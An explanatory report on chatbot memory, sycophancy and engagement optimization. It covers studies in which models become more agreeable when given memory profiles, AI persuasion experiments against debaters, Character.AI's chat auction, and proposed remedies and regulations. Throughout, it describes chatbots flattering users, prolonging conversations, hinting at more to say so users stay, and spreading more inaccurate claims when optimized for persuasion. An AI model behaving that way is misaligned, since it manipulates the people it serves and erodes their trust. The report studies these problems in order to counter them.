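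OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory since these people used it, so newer summaries may contain different information. Dir.bg also quotes the lead author, Abhisek Dash, warning that a chatbot could deepen political polarization if it confirmed people's beliefs to keep them as users. The study didn't test that or measure whether memory made anyone more likely to return.

### Memory and agreement

Jain and colleagues tested whether giving a model more information about a user makes it more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

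Each model gave advice under three conditions: no context, a student's full chat history, and a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
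| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

When given a memory profile, Gemini found no fault with the user in roughly three quarters of its replies, although Reddit readers had faulted the user in every case. In three of the models, the profile raised sycophancy more than the full history did, even though the history contained everything in the profile and much more.

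Jain and colleagues supplied each profile with an instruction to personalize the reply, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Giving a model the same instruction with a stranger's profile would help separate the two effects. Conversation length also seems to have its own effect. When the researchers replaced the students' chats with unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's results deserve less weight because the researchers had to exclude many long histories that made it produce gibberish.

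A second result counts against the idea that models flattered students by exploiting what they knew about them. Students rated how well two of the models, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, had guessed their personalities, and the advice was no more agreeable when the guesses were better.

The same two models also explained policies on ten political subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. Unlike with personal advice, a chat history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored higher than when it couldn't infer them at all, by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The models appear to have tailored political explanations to the views they inferred, while their personal advice seems to have become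 more agreeable for other reasons.

The researchers built a simple memory system for the study because companies don't let outsiders test commercial memory systems through their APIs. Commercial systems could do better or worse, and companies have since released newer models. GPT 5.1's results suggest that a model can use memory without becoming more sycophantic, at least in these conflicts. The study measured agreement but not return visits, so it can't show whether the more agreeable replies would have brought the students back.

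### The auction of Character.AI's chats

Stored conversations can also outlast the company that collected them. When Character.AI put its business up for auction in bankruptcy, the assets included chats from more than 21 million American accounts. In *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats*, Constantin (2026) reports that some users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters presented as therapists or doctors. The sale also included users' profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

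Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plan. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. They also objected to the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs, which was formed in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose its bid as the starting point for the auction. The investment firm Octave Advisors later emerged as the bidder's backer.

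Smirks and Pangs first offered $10 million. Its winning bid of about $32 million included $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*, and the court set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The price covers the apps, the brand and the AI models as well as the chats, so it can't be used to determine what the chats alone are worth.

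According to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, Character.AI said the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the data moves with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. This is a fair point, since many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for years. The chats are also valuable to a new owner because, without them, every user would have to start again and could do so just as well on a rival's app.

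The company excluded the accounts of users under 18 from the sale. This presumably doesn't protect children who gave a false age when they signed up.

The states and the company also disagreed about deletion. According to the states, the buyer would have no duty to honour requests to delete data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The contract, however, excludes data that Character.AI was legally required to delete before the sale closed, and it gives the buyer records of users' consent and deletion requests (Exame, *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats*, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if the states mean requests made after the sale. In that case, someone who deleted their account before the sale closed would be in a stronger position than someone who did so afterwards.

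The contract also transfers training data and the models. Deleting a chat doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Infobae reports that Anita Gurumurthy, director of the Indian organization IT for Change, suggested that the law should require companies to warn users before such a transfer so they can delete their data first.

### When people ask for memory

An obvious reply to these worries is that people want memory. It saves them from repeating themselves, and someone managing an illness or a long project may need an assistant that keeps track of it. In the archives Dash and colleagues studied, 25 of the 80 participants had asked ChatGPT at least once to save or change a memory.

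But a user who asks an assistant to remember a nut allergy hasn't thereby agreed to let it record their loneliness, or to let a company use either fact to predict what will bring them back. The participants made only 84 such requests in total, while ChatGPT saved nearly 2,000 other memories without being asked. Users may well have been glad of many of these memories and could have deleted the rest, but we can't tell how many users knew they existed.

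Easy export would do the most to help users switch assistants. A saved fact is plain text, which a user can copy into another assistant in seconds. Years of chats are harder to move. Character.AI let users download their data, and the participants in Dash and colleagues' study got their archives from OpenAI, but these files are of little use until another service can read them. Even then, exporting the data doesn't delete the original, so two companies hold the same private information.

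Deletion addresses the risk that a company or its successor will misuse the information. It works best when one command removes a subject everywhere, so the user doesn't have to search through chats, notes and files. But OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Few people are likely to review their saved memories regularly, which is an argument for letting some of them expire. A company could keep a note about an allergy until the user removes it but delete one about feeling lonely after a month. Dash and colleagues similarly distinguish lasting goals from passing emotions, but only to classify memories. ChatGPT now revises its memories as time passes, so that it doesn't describe a past holiday as a future one. This keeps the record accurate but doesn't necessarily shorten it.

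Another approach is to keep sensitive facts from entering memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a user's question before sending it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a general question about strategies for quitting. They report that more than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But the assistant then can't adapt its advice to someone who is struggling to quit, even though that person may have wanted it to.

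Memory-free modes let people make this choice one conversation at a time. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory, temporary chats did not use it at all, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. By late 2026, temporary chats still saved nothing to memory, but they could use existing memories unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before starting. Users who remember the old rule could easily miss the change.

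A memory-free chat also gives people a simple way to check for flattery. A user who is told they did nothing wrong in a quarrel can ask again without personalization and compare the two answers. Jain and colleagues suggest that models could make this comparison automatically and offer another point of view when they detect too much agreement. That would protect more people, since the users who most enjoy being told they are right are probably the least likely to ask again.

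## Forecasts that stronger optimizers will exploit users more effectively

Companies already train chatbots on engagement and store information about their users. Several researchers and executives expect this combination to become more dangerous as the underlying models keep improving, because systems aimed at engagement will get better at finding and using human weaknesses.

The forecast that stronger optimizers will exploit users more effectively only compares future systems with current ones, so it could be true even if nobody ever builds an irresistible chatbot. It is about systems exploiting users' weaknesses. If people spend more time with a new assistant because it is more useful, that is not evidence for the forecast.

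The forecast needs four premises:

1. Companies keep optimizing for engagement.
2. Models get better at predicting and influencing people.
3. Training turns that ability towards engagement.
4. Users, companies and regulators don't adapt fast enough to cancel the gain.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole forecast only about 41%.

### The forecasters and their record

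The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the most general version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. That person can learn by trial and error which messages work on Bob, but not how to help him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that quickly enough to learn from it. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap between easily measured goals and harder ones by trying huge numbers of strategies, until the pursuit of profit mostly means things like manipulating consumers. He expects people to correct the measurable proxies for a while, but eventually the system would become too complex for them to fix.

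*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that Christiano's argument requires machine learning to favour measurable goals much more strongly than human institutions already do. His forecast is hard to score because he gave no dates or quantities.

He was describing what happens if researchers fail at "intent alignment", which means getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, and he thought they would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. But success would do little to protect users from engagement optimization, because an obedient system will lengthen sessions if its operator wants longer ones. In the comments, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse problems such as click-maximizing manipulation on Facebook. That would require the companies that profit from the manipulation, or someone with power over them, to want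 it reversed.

Daniel Kokotajlo came closer to describing today's companion apps in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), where he imagined chatbots with millions of daily users that companies continually optimize for engagement. Chai was doing much of this by 2023. He also suggested that someone could retrain such chatbots to promote an ideology, whereas the best-documented complaints about companion apps concern attachment and self-harm. He expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

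In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes made the forecast easier to check by defining three systems according to the effect each would have on a person about half the time.

| System | Effect on the person | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Trusts the AI over other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion bot | Forms a bond over some months with an AI that influences their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would, in any direction its owner chooses | 30% |
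| Assistant bot | Turns to the AI for advice before friends, lets it filter the news and becomes locked in to the product | 30% |

Each probability is the chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, the system would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up". She thought these systems might be possible in five to ten years, a period that began in 2026.

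The forecast about companion bots has partly come true. Many Replika users report a romantic relationship with their companion, but these users chose a companion app, and their reports don't show that its owner could steer their opinions. Barnes's warning about customer feedback has proved more accurate. She wrote that training on it naively would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, and four years later OpenAI said that its thumbs-up data had probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

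In October 2023, Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He predicted "some very strange outcomes" but did not elaborate, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure*. In 2025, he was more worried about AI persuading people accidentally than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Accidental persuasion is closer to the forecast about optimizing for engagement, because a system trained to bring people back can change their beliefs without anyone intending it.

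Karpathy made a more recent version of the forecast, arguing that a video generator can search for videos that no catalogue contains. In the post that The Algorithmic Bridge quotes, he mentions optimizing videos for pupil dilation, a reaction viewers don't consciously control.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Altman's 2023 forecast is the easiest to test because researchers can compare AI directly with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral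 subject.

The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their past conversations.

The table shows how many points each group moved people towards the assigned view, compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

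| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers by 7 pence.

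These results largely confirm Altman's forecast for text conversations between strangers. They don't show how AI would do in speech or face to face, or compared with a friend or doctor the person already trusts.

The AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI could have won this way without finding anyone's personal weakness.

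But the number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were true. Participants also barely noticed falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. Being swayed by the sheer number of claims is arguably a weakness in itself, and most people seem to share it.

### What makes a model more persuasive

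Whether future models will be more persuasive depends on what makes a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 76,977 people in the UK, 707 political issues and models of very different sizes. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. The table shows how much different changes added to this effect.

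| Change | Extra points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.50 |
| A reward model choosing replies, with open models | 2.32 |
| A reward model choosing replies, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The gain from scale is modest, and uncertain for the most advanced models. Among commercial models, which their developers trained in different ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with a confidence interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Later training, the stage where a company would add an engagement reward, made more difference than size.

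The reward model worked much like Chai's. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict changes in belief, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made a small open model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiment was cheap next to the $100 million that Barnes had calculated would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour.

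Commercial models may have gained less because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. A company that used reinforcement learning could change the replies themselves, so gains larger than 0.63 points may be possible.

Picking replies this way also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. But when the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it produced more false claims and was no more persuasive. Optimizing for persuasion can therefore make a chatbot less truthful even when the falsehoods don't make it more persuasive.

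The small effect of personalization is the best evidence against the idea that an AI will persuade people by using personal information about them. The researchers tried three methods of personalization. All three used people's own explanations of their views, and two also used details such as age and party. None increased persuasion by more than one point.

However, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If personalization moved 2% of users by 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the study found. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to single out a vulnerable 2%. The models in the persuasion study also had far less information than an assistant could collect in months of conversation.

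### Effects that fade

Most of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a result indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

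This is reassuring about a single conversation, but companion apps and assistants talk to the same people repeatedly. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the effect survives each month. The effect of a single conversation would fall below one point after three months. With a new conversation every month, the effect just after each one would be 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and would approach 16.7.

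Barnes also argued, without doing the arithmetic, that a system can keep someone persuaded by getting them to return before the effect wears off. She thought the main limit on persuasion was the time a persuader could spend with each person, and that a chatbot's influence might be more like an opinionated spouse's than an advertisement's. But the earlier calculation assumes that each conversation works as well as the first. People might get used to the arguments or tire of them, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

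### Holding someone for months

A chatbot that can persuade people may still fail to keep them as users. The experiments paid people to take part, and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes of their free time debating policy with a chatbot. An engagement system has to bring users back every day, when they could be working, sleeping, seeing friends or using other apps. Users also remember how earlier visits made them feel, so someone who lost an argument to a chatbot may not want to talk to it again.

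One result from the debating experiments suggests that persuading people and keeping them in a conversation are separate abilities. Participants could leave after the second turn, but they stayed for an average of 6.5 turns with the normal AI, 6.4 with the slowed-down AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. Slowing the AI down removed its lead over the debaters in persuasion, but people still talked to it for longer. Some of that difference may have come from the rules, since a conversation also ended after ten turns or if either side was inactive for four minutes.

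Feedback on retention is also noisier than feedback on persuasion, and it takes weeks to collect, whereas a persuader can learn within minutes whether an argument worked. Chai's results suggest that a company can get better at prolonging a chat without getting equally better at bringing people back.

Users' attention is also limited. Character.AI's remaining users reportedly averaged two hours a day, so even a perfect optimizer could increase that at most eightfold, to about 16 waking hours. If all companies improved their optimizers together, they would compete for the same time, and each app's usage might hardly change. Users could still be worse off, because every app would be using stronger tactics just to keep its share.

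### From persuasion to engagement

The assumption that companies will keep pursuing engagement looks safe for now, given Chai's methods and OpenAI's reported target for daily users. However, computing costs may push companies towards return visits and subscriptions instead of long sessions.

There is much less evidence on whether stronger models would be better at exploiting users. Larger reward models lengthened Chai's conversations more, which fits the forecast, but the company's blend of small chatbots retained more users than the much larger GPT-3.5. General ability therefore seems to matter less than what a company trains the model to do, at least for models of that ability.

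### Whether people adapt in time

Users sometimes punish manipulation. They complained about GPT-4o's flattery within days, and people who read clingy farewells from companion chatbots said they would be more likely to quit the app.

Competition could strengthen this effect. In a 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Sam Altman said that taking payment to recommend a worse hotel over a better one would probably be catastrophic for users' relationship with ChatGPT. The threat of losing users' trust is credible in this case because people find out that a hotel is bad when they arrive. The threat is weaker for tactics that users don't notice or mind, such as a companion chatbot hinting that it has one more thing to say.

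Kokotajlo argued that feedback speed might determine whether people can learn to resist manipulation as fast as companies improve at it. People have learned to resist old forms of propaganda, but propagandists also learned slowly then, whereas a chatbot company can learn from all its users at once. If a company finds a new tactic every month and people take six months to become immune to each one, about six tactics will be working at any time, but if people take only a week, no tactic will be working most of the time.

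People may also learn to be generally suspicious, which would protect them from many tactics at once, as De Freitas's finding about curiosity suggests. But telling people they are talking to an AI may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Measurements that could settle the question

Rising retention wouldn't confirm the forecast, because better models are also more useful. To test it, a company would need to build two versions of each new model, one trained on engagement and one not, and compare how much each version's users later regret the time they spent.

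For example, suppose engagement training adds 10 minutes of daily use to this year's model, and users regret 4 of them. If it adds 15 minutes to next year's model and users regret 9, that supports the forecast. If they regret only 3, they valued most of the extra time. Since a chatbot might change what its users regret, the company should also ask them beforehand what they would regret.

Other measurements would test particular premises:

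| Measurement | Result that would support the forecast | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the most affected 2% of users | Harm to them grows as models improve | They respond much like everyone else |
| Weekly persuasion over a year | Effects build up | Later conversations add almost nothing |
| The same tactic used twenty times | It still works at the end | It wears off before the company finds another |
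| Months of chat history added to the model's input | Unwanted use rises much more than with basic personal details | The gain stays as small as in the political experiments |

Chatbot companies could run most of these tests with data they already collect, but outsiders would find it difficult. Even the researchers who tested the debaters published only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow them to share the rest, partly because conversations labelled with their effects on people could be used to train more persuasive models.

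## Other objectives, company commitments and legal limits

The most direct way to stop a system from exploiting people for engagement is to train it for a different objective. Companies can also promise to limit what they optimize, and governments can force them to. These remedies differ in how much they change the system. A new training objective affects every reply, while a pop-up suggesting a break leaves the replies as they were.

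### Asking users what they value

A company can ask users whether something was worth their time. It can't ask about every item, so it trains a model on the answers it gets and uses the model's predictions for the rest:

score = predicted engagement + w × predicted survey answer

The number w sets how much the survey counts. YouTube has long used surveys to bring its recommendations closer to what satisfies viewers, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

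Survey answers are scarce. If a platform asks about one view in 1,000 and 5% of users respond, 100 million views produce 100 million records of watch time but only 5,000 survey answers. A model's predictions of those answers will therefore contain larger errors, which a strong optimizer can exploit.

A chatbot also talks to the user just before the survey appears. Training could teach it to end with a warm summary of how much it has helped, which might raise the rating without improving the advice.

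Surveying users a month later gives them time to discover that the advice was bad, but by then they may have received hundreds of replies, each with a tiny effect on their survey answers. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 40,000 users in each group. Dissatisfied users may also have left. If 40 of 100 users are dissatisfied and 30 of them quit, the satisfaction rate rises from 60% to 86%, although nobody is happier. A company could correct for these departures by surveying former users too, but the answers would still reflect any change the system had caused in what people want.

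### Instructions in the user's own words

Language models let people describe what they want in more detail than buttons do. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a system that lets users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

When a platform adds a score for how well each post fits the user's request, as in the gardening example, the ranking depends on the weight of that score. In the table of Instagram-style scores, the political quarrel has an engagement score of 0.58 and the tap repair has 0.45. Suppose a user asks for practical posts, and a language model rates the quarrel's fit at 0.2 and the tap repair's at 0.9. If fit has a weight of 0.1, the quarrel still ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.54. At a weight of 0.3, the tap repair ranks higher, by 0.72 to 0.64. The company chooses this weight, and the user usually can't see it.

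A generator can also follow the wording of an instruction while defeating its purpose. If a user tells a companion chatbot not to beg them to stay, engagement training can still favour replies that hint it has one more thing to say. The chatbot could even influence what the user asks for, for example by suggesting that they request longer conversations.

### Well-being and preference shifts

A company could reward well-being by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot, giving both groups a questionnaire some weeks later, and favouring the version with the better average. Training on this result is harder because the result is one number for thousands of replies. The company would need a reward model to predict which replies improve well-being, and that model could reward the wrong replies. Telling someone to have a lump checked may lower their mood for a week, so a chatbot trained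 on reported mood could learn to avoid giving bad news.

Carroll and colleagues simulated a penalty for preference shifts, which reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalty has a different weakness, which is that it covers only preferences that the company's model tracks. If the model tracks only interest in politics and sport, a companion chatbot could make the user more dependent on it without changing either interest.

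### A field test of five alternatives

Researchers can test some other objectives without a platform's permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi et al., 2024) describes how a browser extension can intercept a person's feed and reorder the posts before they appear.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used this method on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. All five used language models to classify posts. The table shows each alternative's effect on an index of polarization, which combined feelings about the two parties with comfort about having friends from the other side.

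| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
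| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The study tested ten main outcomes, and at the usual 5% threshold, ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Stray and colleagues cite two other field experiments that found reductions of 2.1 and 0.96 points, and these findings make the result more believable.

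The rankers cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. A company may therefore be able to change its objective without losing engagement, because its current ranking may not maximize engagement. However, the extension only worked on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). Add News, which did the most to reduce polarization, also had the worst effect on reported experience (−0.068 SD). A company that ranked by user surveys would probably have rejected it. Objectives other than engagement can therefore conflict with each other, and someone has to choose between what users like and what might be good for society.

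The experiment couldn't show how people would game the new scores, because the posts' writers had no reason to adapt to those scores. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would post more constructively if platforms adopted such rankings. Some would, but others might learn to open an insult with "I'm curious what people think". A generator trained directly on the classifier's score could find such phrases much faster than people could.

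### Counting other people's approval

For a chatbot, another option is to stop treating the user's approval as sufficient. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained models on conflicts between people. The method has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists people whom the user's conduct could affect and picks the three most relevant.
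2. The model in training writes ten replies, some of them from other people's points of view.
3. The frozen copy classifies each reply as supporting the user or pushing back, then judges whether each of the three people and the user would accept that stance.
4. A variant of DPO teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone rejects.

For example, a busy researcher asks whether to let AI write their reviews of other people's papers. A reply about the importance of self-care might please the researcher, but the papers' authors would reject it. A reply saying that the researcher owes colleagues a proper reading might be acceptable to everyone.

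The table shows average results for four open models. The ideal figure in every row is zero.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a stated plan to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a Reddit poster whom other users found at fault | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Tells both sides of the same conflict that they did nothing wrong | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap between the model's and people's endorsement rates on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

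These are large improvements, and the method needed no human labels. The first and last rows count only replies that clearly took a side, and most replies on general advice did not. The trained model also found fault with more Reddit posters who had done nothing wrong.

The new objective is still a proxy, and one model showed signs of over-optimization. On general advice, it endorsed the user about 83% of the time both before training and after the first round, 70% after the second, and 45% after the third. People endorsed the user slightly more than half the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that further training would lower the model's rate further. The method also sometimes made the model answer as one of the people in the story and describe its own hurt feelings. This happened in 27% of replies about harmful plans, until an extra stage of training cut it to 5%.

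The experiment didn't test whether people would keep using the trained chatbot. They might not, because people in the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues preferred affirming advice and were more willing to return for it. A company that adopts this objective but still uses retention to choose which version to release could discard the improvement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

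OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares more about whether users accomplish what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence of usefulness. People could equally return out of habit or dependence. The statement also doesn't rule out the target that employees reported two months later, to increase daily users by 5%.

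OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public account of how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the section "No other objectives" also commits the company to optimizing replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is a stronger promise, but OpenAI decides which time is beneficial. It could get this wrong in good faith, since a conversation with an AI companion can relieve loneliness that evening without helping over several weeks.

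OpenAI's Model Spec covers the model, not the whole product, so it wouldn't cover a notification that urges people to come back. It is also unclear whether choosing between two versions by how often users return counts as optimizing replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the spec.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming. Kleinberg and colleagues used a similar standard, in which only the reflective self's preferences count. Anthropic's standard is hard to apply in a single conversation because neither Claude nor the user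 may know how the user will feel about the habit in six months.

OpenAI's promise is more specific about what the company won't optimize, while Anthropic's gives the model more guidance about what to do instead. Both companies still benefit when people return. Anthropic writes in its constitution that commercial success supports its research and influence. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo writes that a central question in OpenAI's work on customization is how to put long-term value above short-term satisfaction.

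### What outsiders can verify

Both companies publish some of their own test results. Anthropic has reported how Claude handles conversations about self-harm and how far the company has reduced sycophancy. OpenAI has released scenarios for testing whether a model breaks rules in the Model Spec. These tests can't show what the companies rewarded in training.

| Claim | How outsiders could test it | What they still couldn't see |
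|---|---|---|
| Replies serve the user | Send goodbyes, false beliefs and one-sided accounts of quarrels | How the model treats real users after months of conversation |
| Training doesn't reward time spent | Look for replies that prolong conversations | The reward, its weights and the training data |
| Retention doesn't decide which version the company releases | Interview employees or obtain documents in a lawsuit | Most A/B results and the reasons for most decisions |
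| Advertisements don't affect answers | Compare accounts with and without advertisements | Changes that affect both kinds of account |

The second and third claims matter most for engagement, and outsiders have the least evidence about them. A model that never discourages users from leaving may still have come from a process that favoured return visits. As with the companion apps, a reply that does discourage them doesn't prove that anyone trained for engagement. To check these claims, an auditor would need the reward, the results of each A/B test and a record of why the company chose the version it released.

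### Advertising in ChatGPT

In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users on the free plan and the cheapest subscription. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes.

Advertising changes how much an extra message is worth to OpenAI. Suppose a reply costs 0.2 cents to generate, and an advertisement that earns 2 cents appears after every fifth reply. Ten extra replies then cost OpenAI 2 cents. They bring in nothing directly from a subscriber who sees no advertisements, but they bring in 4 cents from someone who does, for a profit of 2 cents. This gives OpenAI a reason to prolong conversations that it would otherwise want to keep short.

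If advertisers pay for clicks or purchases instead, revenue depends more on the subject of a conversation than on its length. An hour about grief may earn less than two minutes about running shoes. Keeping advertisements out of the answers wouldn't remove the incentive to steer people towards shopping, which ChatGPT could still do with an innocent question such as "Do you have the right shoes?" The "No other objectives" commitment should forbid training it to do this for revenue, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish such steering from ordinary helpfulness.

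### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Legislators removed from the bill the requirement aimed most directly at engagement, which would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use.

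Draft rules for human-like AI services, which China's internet regulator proposed in December 2025, went further. They barred companies from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. They also barred emotional companions from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which would cover many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. China's rules on these services took effect in July 2026.

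A ban on making dependence a design goal addresses the training objective more directly than a disclosure does, but it again raises the problem of intent. A company could train on session length and truthfully deny that its employees wanted users to become dependent. The ban would work better if regulators could inspect the reward and treat it as evidence of that goal when it rises with compulsive use.

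### From social media verdicts to chatbot lawsuits

In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and ruled for a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The verdict concerned harm to one person from platforms that mainly rank other people's posts.

In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram to end a trial over teenage addiction, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The settlement may change Meta's products more than the verdict does, but it isn't a finding that the claims were true.

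American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawsuits about addiction have focused on design. That protection is harder for a chatbot company to claim, because its own model writes the replies. But plaintiffs still have to show that the replies caused the harm.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to warn chatbot companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Replika, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and emotional dependence, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

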